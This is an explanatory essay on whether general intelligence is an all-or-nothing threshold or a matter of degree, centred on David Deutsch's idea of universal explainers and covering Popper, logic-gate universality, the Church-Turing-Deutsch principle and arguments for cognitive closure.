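# Is general intelligence a threshold or a matter of degree? Universal explainers and bounded creativity

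## What is the dispute about?

People who study minds disagree about whether general intelligence is a threshold or a matter of degree. General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to take on any kind of problem, including kinds that are new to the thinker. On the threshold view, a mind either has this ability or lacks it, while on the degree view, a mind can have more or less of it or have it in a partial form.

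David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, defends a threshold. He holds that a mind either can create explanations without limit or cannot create them at all, and that humans have this ability while animals and present AI systems lack it. In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put the phrase "bounded creativity" to him while asking about a cat that jumps on a door handle to open the door. The phrase is a good name for what is in dispute, a real but limited ability to come up with new ideas and test them.

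Deutsch gives "explanation" and "creativity" his own meanings, and he took many of his basic ideas from the philosopher of science Karl Popper.

### Guessing and testing

Popper's account of how knowledge grows is called conjecture and refutation. It begins with a problem, often something that has not gone as expected. Someone guesses at an answer, which is the conjecture. They then work out what else would have to be true if the guess were right and check whether it is, or they find an argument against the guess without making any observations. They drop or repair a guess that fails, and its failure becomes a new problem.

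Suppose a desk lamp does not come on. Its owner guesses that the bulb has burnt out. If so, a new bulb should light, but she screws one in and the lamp stays dark. Her guess has failed, unless the new bulb is also dead, which is another guess she can test in another lamp. Perhaps the socket has no power, but her phone charges from it, which rules that out. Then she wonders whether the wire has broken inside the cable, close to the plug where it always bends. She bends it the other way and the lamp flickers. Popper would say only that the broken-wire guess has survived a test it could easily have failed. The flicker does not prove the guess, because a loose contact inside the plug would also make the lamp flicker.

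The dark lamp looked the same under all three guesses, and she could see no broken wire, so she had to come up with that idea herself. Popper rejected induction, the doctrine that people arrive at theories by generalising from what they observe. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) summarises his view that theories are "bold conjectures" that people invent to solve problems. Its example is Anaxagoras, who proposed around 450 BC that the stars are distant suns.

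Part of the case against induction is that any run of observations fits many different rules. *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity* retells an example from Deutsch's book. A woman born in the twentieth century has seen the year begin with 19 every day of her life, yet on 31 December 1999 she does not expect the next day's year to begin that way. Her expectation comes from a theory of how calendars work. Even if she was generalising from a subtler pattern, she must have used something other than the observations to pick that pattern.

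Observation also requires a question. In *The Deutsch Files I*, a January 2024 interview with Naval, Deutsch recalled that Popper once told a lecture audience to "observe" and then waited. Without a question in mind, nobody in the hall could know which of the countless things around them to attend to. Scientific theories are also mostly about things that nobody sees, such as the curvature of space-time. In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch said the evidence for that curvature was a photograph of an eclipse with a dot in one place rather than another. According to a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's collection of excerpts, the role of observation is to choose between guesses that somebody has already made.

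Elton notes that Popper left the question of where guesses come from to psychologists. Most of the argument about thresholds is about what sort of thing can produce new guesses, and whether there are guesses it could never produce.

Some philosophers don't accept the Popperian starting point. The Physics Today review *The Beginning of Infinity* calls Deutsch's treatment of twentieth-century philosophy "close to caricature" and refers readers elsewhere for a fairer picture. But someone who thinks induction works can still ask whether the ability to explain comes all at once.

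### Explanations that are hard to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch keeps Popper's cycle of guessing and criticism and adds that the guesses should aim at explanation, which he defines in the 2009 talk as an assertion about what is there, unseen, that accounts for what is seen. Successful predictions are welcome but are not the goal. Testability is not enough to make an idea worth having, since a crank's prediction that the sun will go out next Tuesday is also testable.

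Deutsch's standard example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone and lets her go on condition that she returns to him regularly. Each year, while she is with him, her mother Demeter's sadness makes the earth cold and barren. The myth is testable. If Demeter's sadness causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once, and a Greek who had heard about Australia's seasons would have known that it does not.

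The trouble is that the Greek could have revised the myth to say that Demeter, when upset, drives the heat from her own surroundings into the other hemisphere. This version fits the new facts but brings us no closer to understanding the seasons. He could also have changed the story without knowing about Australia. Perhaps Persephone was never released but escaped, and comes back each spring to take revenge on Hades by cooling his domain and venting its heat to the surface. That version accounts for the same weather with almost the opposite plot. Countless other details would do as well, because nothing about the seasons requires a marriage contract in particular.

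The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted and keeps pointing the same way in space as the Earth goes round the sun, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. Surfaces that lean away from a source of heat receive less of it. The explanation needs every part, and people know several of the parts independently of the seasons. If both hemispheres had turned out to have summer at the same time, no small adjustment could have saved the theory. Deutsch calls such an explanation "hard to vary" because changing its details spoils its account of the facts. He regards the search for explanations of this sort as the source of all progress, and told the radio station KERA (2011) that it applies in art, morality and political philosophy as well as in science.

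"Hard to vary" is a useful but inexact test. Elton pointed out that nobody had formalised it, and that enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other, so the test works only once someone has said which variations count. The test is also different from simplicity, since "Demeter did it" is about as simple and as easy to vary as an explanation can be.

Good explanations tend to have what Deutsch calls reach, which the glossary entry *Reach* defines as the ability to solve problems beyond the ones they were created for. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains seasonal weather and also explains why the sun's height in the sky changes over the year. Reach separates explanatory knowledge, which is knowing why something is so, from know-how that works without anyone knowing why. Edison got to a light bulb by trial and error, as Elton observes, but it is doubtful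 that anyone could have got to the first nuclear weapon that way, because it required a theory that applied to arrangements of matter that had never existed.

### Universal explainers

A universal explainer is a being that can create and understand any explanation that any being could, given enough time and memory. Deutsch also calls such a being a person, whether it is a human, an extraterrestrial or a machine.

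The definition describes a capacity, which can go unused. Deutsch's example, in Patel's interview, is Brett Hall, a podcaster who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing in his brain prevents it, but he never will, because he will never want it enough to do the learning. Deutsch also argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that our ancestors could already think creatively during hundreds of thousands of years in which they improved almost nothing. He attributes the lack of improvement to cultures that suppressed new ideas. The claim about humans is therefore rather hard to refute, because a person or a whole society that explains nothing new is not, on Deutsch's terms, a counterexample.

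The clause about time and memory matters just as much. Deutsch accepts that no human could finish some calculations within the age of the universe, such as finding the shortest route through a very long list of cities. He attributes this to limits of speed and storage, which better technology can push back, rather than to limits on what a human can understand. So the threshold view allows for enormous differences between people in knowledge, quickness, memory and interest. It rules out only the possibility that one universal explainer could understand an explanation that another never could.

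Deutsch uses "creativity" to mean the ability to produce new explanations, which is not how most writers use the word. The IAI essay *AI artificial imagination* describes creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, the philosopher Lindsay Brainard starts from the commonly accepted conditions of novelty, value and agency. A striking melody would count as creative on either account without explaining anything.

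Deutsch considers novelty and surprise poor evidence of creativity. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest takes a path no wolf has ever taken, but he doesn't consider this creative, because the same inborn program would lead another wolf to do the same in the same circumstances. Nor does he think a chatbot has created something just because it surprises its user. He does consider people creative when they tell a scary story round a campfire, because he takes storytelling to be the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. He declines to define creativity. He told Naval that a definition would set up a formal system, and that anything satisfying it could never step outside that system, as creative thought does. He may be right, but this leaves his critics without a list of what an animal or a machine would have to do to qualify. From here on, "creativity" means making and criticising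 explanations, not artistic originality.

### Four claims, not one

Deutsch's position is a bundle of four claims:

1. The threshold claim: the ability to create explanations is all-or-nothing.
2. The no-limit claim: for a mind above the threshold, nothing that has an explanation is out of reach.
3. The animal claim: non-human animals are below the threshold.
4. The AI claim: present AI systems are below it too.

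People often argue for or against all these claims together, but some could be true and others false. The ability to explain could appear all at once and still cover only part of what there is to explain. If apes turned out to create explanations, that would show that the threshold is lower than Deutsch thinks, not that there is no threshold. Someone who rejects the threshold altogether still has to say how much of the ability a cat has, which could be none.

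Deutsch accepts all four, though not always with the same confidence. The forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes a passage from the 2011 book where he allows that there could be other levels of universality below that of the universal explainer. He knows of no good argument for them, so he "tentatively" assumes that humans got everything in one jump. By January 2024 he was firmer, and told Naval that he did not think there were levels of personhood "in any serious sense".

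The astrophysicist Martin Rees rejects the no-limit claim. In a remark that Deutsch quotes and attacks, Rees says that chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory and that there may be aspects of reality our brains cannot grasp either. Rees and Deutsch agree that humans can understand things apes cannot, but disagree about whether humans face a similar limit. Rees's remark is equally consistent with a threshold that has an upper limit beyond it and with a smooth scale.

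A sharp line can also put animals, including cats, on the same side as people. The blog essay *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* draws the line between systems whose organisation regenerates the conditions for its own existence, such as living cells, and systems whose organisation does not, such as clocks. This threshold concerns something other than explaining, but the essay offers it as a better foundation for what Deutsch's followers want to say about creativity.

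Unlike the other three claims, the AI claim is tied to a particular time. In the same conversation with Naval, Deutsch said of chatbots that "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong". The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Mint reports in *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified. One can argue about whether a proof by a person and a model together meets Deutsch's condition. But even if he gave up the AI claim, he could keep the other three unchanged and count some machines as persons.

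The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, rejects the AI claim. Within a week of the news, a fellow researcher told him that AI is of course incapable of genuine creativity, since no AI has come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström saw this as moving the goalposts. One can agree with him on that without having a view on cats or the limits of human thought. Brainard also denies that present AI is creative, but her reason, that it lacks agency and curiosity, differs from Deutsch's.

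In the January 2022 essay "Contra David Deutsch on AI", Patel disputes the threshold itself, objecting that the idea of universal explainers cannot account for why some animals are smart and some humans are not.

### The degree view

The degree view must claim that minds differ in which explanations they could reach even with unlimited time and memory. Differences in knowledge or speed are not enough, because Deutsch accepts that some people know more or think faster than others. Minds might instead differ in the subjects they can form new ideas about, in how deep their explanations go, or in the kinds of idea they can form at all. An animal's creativity would be bounded, for example, if it could make new guesses about what its paws can move, test them and learn from the failures, but could not form any guess about what the stars are.

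This makes sense only if explanations can be shallow or partial, as some philosophers of science hold. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward examine how widely a generalisation continues to hold as conditions change. A formula that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it gets holds over a narrow range of conditions, and a fundamental law of physics holds over a far wider one. Hitchcock and Woodward count the plant formula as an explanation, though a minimal one. They propose a threshold for counting as explanatory, with a continuum of depth above it. They are writing about generalisations, not minds, but a mind that could produce only shallow explanations is at least easy to imagine, and it is hard to say whether such a mind would be above or below Deutsch's threshold.

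A moderate holder of the degree view could accept that humans climbed the scale step by step and still agree with Deutsch that they now have no ceiling. The strongest form of the view places humans on the same scale as everything else. Every learner has a hypothesis space, the set of all the guesses it can form, and on this view ours has limits just as a chimpanzee's does. The biologist John Haldane expected the universe to be "queerer than we *can* suppose", and Richard Dawkins agrees with him. One commenter in the forum thread on Deutsch suggests that the limits might consist of inborn structures of language or perception that we cannot replace, so that every idea we have must pass through them.

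People who think human intelligence is bounded can accept every success of science and still say that a bounded mind would have successes too, all within its bounds. Such a mind could not recognise the boundary, because that would require forming an idea it cannot form. Another commenter in the thread says the most it could do is notice that it was confused.

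## Why would the ability to explain come all at once?

Most abilities improve gradually, but Deutsch thinks the human ability to explain came from what he calls a jump to universality. In his 2011 book, he bases this on several systems, none of them minds, that became more capable in small steps. Each step left them with some limit, until one more small step let them do everything in their domain.

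### Numerals, alphabets, genes and computers

Numerals are the easiest case to follow. A shepherd who cuts one notch per sheep soon has trouble telling 40 notches from 41. Roman numerals are shorter because they have separate symbols for five, ten, fifty and so on, up to M for a thousand. Past that point a clerk had to repeat M, which is tallying in thousands, or invent another symbol. Each new symbol raised the limit but didn't remove it. Indian mathematicians removed it with a system of ten digits, in which a digit is worth ten times as much for each place it stands further to the left. Those ten digits are enough to write every whole number, and the methods of adding and multiplying taught in school work on numbers of any length.

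People can also come very close to a jump and not make it. In the third century BC, Archimedes devised names for numbers large enough to count the grains of sand that would fill the universe. His scheme stopped at a 1 followed by 80,000 million million zeros. If he had let the construction repeat without end, it would have named every whole number, and Deutsch puzzles over why he did not.

The other examples follow the same pattern. A script with one sign per word needs a new sign for every new word, whereas an alphabet can spell new words with its existing letters. The genetic code, by which cells translate DNA into proteins, took its present form when living things were very simple, and oak trees and whales now use the same code. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine could tabulate only one class of mathematical functions. His later design, the Analytical Engine, took its instructions from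 punched cards and could in principle have run any program. *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (Nielsen, 2015) compares a computer to a car that can also become a bicycle, an aeroplane, a submarine or a spaceship.

All these systems are digital: they work with separate symbols rather than continuous quantities. Deutsch thinks this is essential, because small errors in a continuous quantity accumulate and cannot be corrected. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that DNA is entirely digital, since no mutation can change less than one letter, and that thinking also proceeds in discrete steps.

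A universal system covers everything in a particular domain. Decimal numerals can represent every whole number but not the exact square root of two. The English alphabet has no letters for the clicks of Xhosa. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so infinitely many programs are too long for it, though its owner can add memory without redesigning the machine. We can describe each of these domains without mentioning the system that covers it. But the domain of a universal explainer is whatever has an explanation, and nobody knows how to list all the things that do.

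### A threshold made of logic gates

Logic gates, electronic parts whose wires are either on or off, give an example small enough to check by hand. An AND gate turns its output on when both its inputs are on, and an OR gate does so when at least one input is on. Suppose a builder has an unlimited supply of both gates, along with constants, which are wires that are permanently on or off.

She wants to connect two switches to a lamp. The switches have four combinations, and the lamp can be on or off for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible ways for the lamp to behave, each a function of two inputs. She can build only six of them with her parts. The lamp can be always on, always off, a copy of the first switch, a copy of the second, on when both switches are on, or on when either is.

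Someone who has only AND and OR gates cannot build an ordinary staircase light, which has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and where flipping either one always changes the light. Suppose both switches and the light are off. Turning on one switch must turn the light on, and then turning on the other must turn it off. But turning on an input of an AND or OR gate never turns the output off, so the same is true of any circuit made by feeding these gates into one another, however large.

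Her share of the possible functions shrinks very fast as the number of switches grows:

| Switches | Possible functions | Functions she can build | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6 | about 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 256 | 20 | about 1 in 13 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 168 | about 1 in 390 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 7,581 | about 1 in 567,000 |
| 6 | about 18 million million million | 7,828,354 | about 1 in 2.4 trillion |

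If she also has a supply of NOT gates, which are on when their input is off, she can build every function in the table by following a routine procedure. She lists the combinations of switches for which the lamp should be on. For each combination, she builds an AND circuit that is on only for that combination, with a NOT gate on every switch that should be off. She then joins these circuits with OR gates. For the staircase light, this gives "top on and bottom not on, or bottom on and top not on".

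The threshold is sharp, with no intermediate stage. Suppose that instead of NOT gates she gets some other gate that she could not have built before. Somewhere in its truth table, turning on one more input turns the output off. If she uses constants to fix the other inputs at their values at that point, the gate becomes a NOT gate. So adding any gate she could not already build lets her build every gate.

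The example also shows how a repertoire can be large yet such a small fraction of what is possible that someone might round it to zero. Without NOT, she could build 7.8 million functions of six switches and over 2.4 trillion functions of seven, and she would never run out of new ones. Some are useful, such as a lock that opens when any two of three keyholders turn their keys. But the chance that she could build a randomly chosen function of six switches is less than one in two trillion. If a cat had a repertoire like hers, it would have almost none of the human ability, but it would have some. The arithmetic doesn't show whether a cat has even that much.

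Limited repertoires also can't all be ranked in a single order. A builder who has only staircase-light gates and constants can make 8 of the 16 functions of two switches. These include NOT, which the first builder lacked, but exclude AND, which the first builder had.

The jump is sharp only because the supply of NOT gates is unlimited. In the 1950s the mathematician Andrey Markov worked out the fewest NOT gates a circuit needs to compute a given function. *Some Extensions of the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2015) gives his result. Let $d$ be the greatest number of times the lamp can go out as the switches are turned on one after another, in any order. The circuit then needs $\lceil \log_2(d+1) \rceil$ NOT gates, where the brackets mean rounding up. Of the 256 functions of three switches, 20 need none, 190 need one and 46 need two. A builder limited to one NOT gate per circuit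 could therefore build 210 of the 256, compared with 20 if she had none. Even with a thousand switches, nine NOT gates are enough for any function. *Learning circuits with few negations* (2014) also places functions on a scale by the number of NOT gates they need, starting with those that need only AND and OR.

Deutsch's definition of a universal explainer allows unlimited time and memory, which is like allowing unlimited NOT gates. Someone who compares minds given fixed time and memory could find a smooth scale where Deutsch finds a jump, and neither would be wrong.

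An ability can also be present in principle but useless in practice. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (2025) proves that AND and OR gates can compute some functions only with an enormous circuit. The number of gates needed grows exponentially, with an exponent of roughly the cube root of the number of inputs, whereas with NOT gates as well it grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs. For a very large number of inputs, a builder without NOT gates would never finish the circuit, although the function is within her repertoire, and to an observer she would look just like a builder attempting the impossible.

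Mathematicians can prove all this because they have precisely defined functions, the parts and the rules for joining them. Nobody has done the same for explanations. The gates show that an ability can arrive all at once, but Deutsch needs a further argument that the ability to explain did.

### The argument from computation

His main argument is about computers. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

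1. Whatever goes on in any mind is a physical process, and a universal computer with the right program could carry out the same process.
2. A human brain is a universal computer, apart from its limited speed and memory.
3. Technology can extend our speed and memory to match those of any other being.
4. So a human brain, extended if necessary, could run the program of any other mind.
5. So no mind can think anything that ours cannot.

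In his 2019 essay, Deutsch concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", and he applies the same reasoning to extraterrestrials. If the reasoning works, it supports the no-limit claim, or at least the claim that no other mind has wider limits than ours. It does not yet explain why creatures with less than our ability to explain should have none of it.

Step 1 depends on what is now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In the 1930s the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed, in different terms, that a single universal machine could do any calculation that follows fixed rules. Nielsen recounts that Turing admitted the arguments for this were in the end "appeals to intuition". Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, replaced their proposal with the physical claim that one universal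 computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every physical system that finite resources could produce. A perfect simulation is a program that makes the machine give the same outputs as the system for the same inputs, so that no experiment could distinguish them. "Finite means" rules out a machine that does infinitely many things in one step or follows a rule too long to write down.

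Turing's machine does not satisfy the principle if classical physics is true, because a classical object can be in a continuous range of states and there are too few finite inputs to specify them all. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate any real finite system, given what physicists then knew about the forces in nature. A quantum computer calculates the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine, though it can do some tasks faster.

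The principle could still be false. Deutsch gives it the same standing as the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute but which physicists would have to give up if a theory that contradicted it kept passing its tests. He told Naval he had proved only that if quantum theory is true, Turing's conjecture holds in physics. He expects a better theory to replace quantum theory, which is why he told Patel "we know that quantum theory is false". Nielsen wrote in 2015 that nobody had deduced the principle from the laws of physics, even in a weaker version that requires only approximate simulation. He was least sure about processes that involve quantum gravity, such as the evaporation of black holes.

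Most of this uncertainty has little to do with brains, which are warm and wet and don't involve extreme conditions like those near a black hole. The best-known dissenter is Roger Penrose, the physicist who communicated Deutsch's paper to the Royal Society. He later argued that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Without evidence for such physics in the brain, it seems reasonable to accept step 1, at least for a mind's behaviour.

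The claim that a simulated mind would have thoughts is a further one. Pigliucci (2013), a philosopher, complains that people who think minds are computations often cite the Church-Turing thesis as if it proved this, when it doesn't. He is right about that, and Deutsch's physical version of the thesis doesn't prove it either, because it is about outputs. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator does add. Explaining seems more like adding, because if a simulated physicist wrote down a new and correct theory, we would have the theory. Deutsch extends the argument to feelings such as love, where the comparison with a calculator is much less convincing.

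Step 2 runs in the opposite direction from step 1. The principle says that a computer could do what a brain does, while the argument also requires that a brain could do what any computer does. *Computation and the Brain*, an encyclopedia-style survey, ­

deals only with the first direction. According to *Computation and the Brain*, a Turing machine could in a very abstract sense mimic a brain, which on its own reveals little.

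The second direction is easy to establish, perhaps too easy. Anyone who can read, write and follow instructions can work through a computer program with pencil and paper, so people are universal computers, given enough paper. But this ability involves no understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists the conditions for a method to be mechanical in Church and Turing's sense, and one is that it demands "no insight or ingenuity" from the person carrying it out.

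In support of step 3, Deutsch told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than we do, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory without limit, but set the matter aside to ask about software. Deutsch argues similarly against the idea that some concepts need special hardware. If one part of the brain supplied mathematical insight, it would be connected to the rest by electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed which ones to send could replace it. This is reasonable as a claim about what physics permits, but with a large enough extension, it becomes unclear whether the original person is doing the thinking.

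### Why the difference must be in the software

When Patel asked about people who cannot do basic reading tasks, Deutsch brought up apes and conceded that one could have a fully human intellect, which changes what the argument can show. Transferring the program from a human mind would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons. An ape has far less memory than we do, but he guesses that it would be enough, since people use only a little of what they know at any moment. While talking to Patel, for example, he was not using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano. He thinks the experiment would be highly immoral, because it would create a person in deficient hardware. He also told Naval that his own computer could probably run an AGI if he knew how to write the program.

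If that is right, steps 2 and 3 are as true of apes as of humans. An ape's brain could run any program, given more speed and memory, so the argument would show that an ape's mind can think anything that any other mind can. Deutsch rejects this conclusion because he thinks apes lack the necessary program. But then humans also need more than universal hardware. They need a program that can already take in any explanation, and the argument was supposed to settle whether they have one.

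Deutsch has argued that the program must depend on relatively few differences in DNA, since humans have it and apes do not. But those differences might be like the NOT gate, which can produce only 6 of the 16 functions of two switches when it is combined with constants but not with AND and OR. A small addition can complete an ability whose other parts already exist, so apes may have some of what goes into explaining.

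Patel's own challenge was about differences between people. He said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could. He accepts that brain damage can put a person below the threshold, but he thinks a quarter of the population is far too many to be explained by faulty hardware. In his view, those people have different knowledge and interests, and might first have to learn a great deal about an unfamiliar culture.

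Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart. He said their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores from taking the test twice. Deutsch suggested that adults might unknowingly treat children who look alike in similar ways. He conceded that neither the hardware theory nor the software theory really explains the result. His suggestion is easy to vary by his own standard, because almost any unnoticed trait would explain the result as well. But the result does not refute his view either. Test scores can reflect speed, memory and interest, and he expects people to differ in all three. He also allows that genes can supply some of the mind's starting software, so long as the person can change it later.

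Deutsch cannot say what the program is. There is no theory of it, and he told Naval that without one, proving anything about AGI is impossible. His 2019 essay instead describes an AGI as a program with no fixed test of what counts as a successful output. He says it creates its own objectives and revises them as it runs, and that nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think without running it.

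This description suggests why the ability might be all-or-nothing. A chess program cannot question its goal, so that goal limits all its ideas. If a mind can criticise and replace any of its ideas, including its goals and its methods of criticism, then no particular idea confines it. However, a mind might be able to revise most of its assumptions but not all of them. Even if it could produce new ideas for ever, it might not be able to reach every idea, just as the builder with only AND and OR gates can keep building circuits for ever without making a staircase light work.

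### Does running a program amount to understanding it?

A clerk could receive the complete program of an extraterrestrial physicist's mind, written as instructions simple enough to follow by hand. After an absurdly long time, the clerk's sheets of paper would contain a new theory, reasoned out in the extraterrestrial's own concepts. The clerk would have carried out every step but might not understand any of the theory.

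One can reply that the clerk is only the hardware, and that the understanding belongs to the program. If so, the extraterrestrial understands the theory, and the clerk runs the extraterrestrial's program.

This also happens in Deutsch's thought experiment about the ape. After the transfer, there is a person where the ape used to be, and nobody would say the ape had come to understand quantum theory.

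So step 5 does not follow from step 4. A brain might be able to host a mind that understands something even if the person whose brain it is could not come to understand it by guessing and criticising from the ideas they already have. If rewriting the neurons counts as coming to understand, apes are universal explainers too. If it does not, the universality of the hardware is very little evidence of what humans can learn.

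Sympathetic accounts of Deutsch's views often pass over the gap between computing something and explaining it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* infers directly from the universality of computers that reality "can be computed and therefore explained". But a perfect simulation, as Deutsch defined it in 1985, only has to match the outputs of the thing it simulates. A perfect simulation of the weather would produce winter at the right time in each hemisphere, and someone who had never heard of the tilt of the Earth's axis could run it without learning why.

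People can also understand what they cannot compute. Deutsch points out that electronic calculators are possible only because the laws of physics happen to allow machines that add and multiply. If the laws had been different, we might still have known about addition and used it in proofs without being able to perform it. The ability to compute and the ability to explain can each exist without the other, and a being that is universal in one need not be universal in the other.

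Explanatory universality is therefore a further conjecture. It may be true, and universal computation removes one reason to doubt it, which is that our brains might be the wrong sort of machine. Some explanations might still be beyond us for other reasons, depending on what finite minds can take in.

### An attempt to state it mathematically

A precise version of the conjecture would at least let people look for a proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) made a start in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what an artificial neural network does by finding the mechanisms inside it. Researchers in this field have a practical interest in whether a machine could rely on ideas that no human can grasp, because they could not finish their work if it did.

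Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine understands with the concepts a human understands. Some of the machine's concepts may be unfamiliar to people but learnable with effort and a good explanation. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little or not at all. In the strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". In the weak form, they can understand most of it. The conjecture allows humans as much time as they need, along with memory devices and other tools.

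Ayonrinde and Jaburi model their principle on the Church-Turing thesis. Any universal Turing machine can simulate any other, and they would like to show that, similarly, some intelligences can understand any other intelligence of the same class. They leave the proof and the definitions of the classes to future work, and do not say how to tell whether two intelligences belong to the same class. They offer no arguments that the principle is true.

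Computer scientists had much more evidence for the Church-Turing thesis than anyone has for a similar threshold in explanation. Several people had defined computation independently, and their definitions covered the same functions. Deutsch also notes that engineers who add parts to a computer soon reach a point where adding more doesn't let it compute any new functions. No two definitions of explanation are precise enough to compare in this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, the ability to recover many observations from a short description, but they add that a zip file compresses its contents without making them easier to understand.

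The unspecified classes also leave room for the degree view. Deutsch's claim requires either that there is only one class of explainers or that humans belong to the highest. If humans were in the middle of several ranked classes, the strong principle could be true of every intelligence in our class while minds in higher classes understood things we never could.

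## Are there explanations that no human mind could grasp?

Several philosophers and scientists think that some truths will always be out of our reach. Most of them reason from biology that, because every other organ can do some things and not others, it would be strange if the brain were an exception.

### Arguments from the structure of the mind

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a compact version of this argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets it out in steps. Anything that has beliefs and learns must have some built-in structure, since a brick has none and learns nothing. Built-in structure restricts which beliefs a mind can hold. So there are true and important beliefs about the world that we cannot hold. Fodor called this condition epistemic boundedness. He also held the unusual view that people build complex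 concepts out of simple ones and that all the simple ones, even "proton", are inborn. If he was right, we would be lucky if our inborn concepts included everything a true science needs.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion by comparing science with language. He thinks children can learn a language from patchy evidence because an inborn grammar rules out most possible grammars. It would also prevent a child from learning, in the ordinary way, an extraterrestrial language that broke its rules. Chomsky conjectures that we also have a "science-forming faculty", which lets us arrive at some theories and puts others beyond us. He calls questions we could answer "problems" and questions we never could "mysteries", though he doesn't think anyone can draw a sharp line between them. How parents pass on their traits, for example, was a problem even before anyone had heard of DNA,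 because people were capable of working it out.

Colin McGinn, another philosopher, named particular mysteries. In a 1989 paper he defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of that property, as a dog's cannot extend to the properties of electrons. He thinks we are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness, and he later said much the same about free will, the self and meaning. He thinks all of these have ordinary scientific explanations rather than supernatural ones, but that we understand things by finding simple elements and the laws by which they combine, as we do with words in a sentence or lines in geometry. Consciousness does not seem to be made from parts of the brain in that way.

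Vlerick accepts that biology restricts how we think, but rejects the inference that some truths are therefore out of our reach. Two minds can represent the same thing differently. One creature might locate a point by its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Another might divide the area into frames, divide the frame containing the point into smaller frames, and repeat this until the frame is small enough. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, yet it can locate any point as precisely as the first.

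This shows that a restriction can be harmless, but ours may not be. A creature that could write only finite decimals could never write one third exactly, and the builder with only AND and OR gates cannot make a staircase light work. But ten digits are enough to write every whole number, so a small inborn stock doesn't guarantee a limit. To say whether our built-in structure excludes anything, we would have to know what that structure is and what there is to explain. Fodor wrote only that he found it hard to see how a mind with structure could avoid such limits.

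Vlerick also objects that these arguments leave out the tools people think with. McGinn once compared thinking with moving about, saying that we walk easily, swim with effort and shouldn't attempt to fly, but people do fly in aeroplanes. Similarly, Kant argued that humans could conceive of space and time only as absolute, and Einstein used mathematics and instruments to conceive of them otherwise. McGinn could answer that consciousness calls for a new kind of concept, which no amount of calculation will supply. Vlerick thinks tools change how people reason as well as how much they can do. To prove closure, he says, someone would have to show that no possible tool could help. Nobody could show that about tools that don't exist yet, so the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that we are not closed to anything.

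### Apes, dogs and paramecia

Rees's comparison with chimpanzees and quantum theory doesn't depend on any account of how minds work. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, Rees (2014) argues against the belief stated in the title. He thinks the human intellect "may hit the buffers", though in most fields there is a long way to go first. The science writer John Horgan agrees with him in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, because natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That argument seems to prove too much, because it would also lead us to expect that nobody understands anything about black holes, and physicists understand a good deal about them. Horgan would probably reply that their understanding is shallower than it looks, since he says that even most physicists don't really comprehend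 quantum mechanics.

Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, starts from the same mismatch in the essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). Intelligence has drawbacks for an animal, yet humans can do modern mathematics, which our ancestors did not need to survive. Deutsch would explain this surplus as a jump to universality, since a brain that could explain anything could explain black holes, even if no ancestor needed it to. Wolpert suspects that the surplus is much smaller than we think. All our science and mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. By a lucky coincidence, such strings may be enough to describe everything there is, or they may seem enough only because we cannot conceive of anything they leave out.

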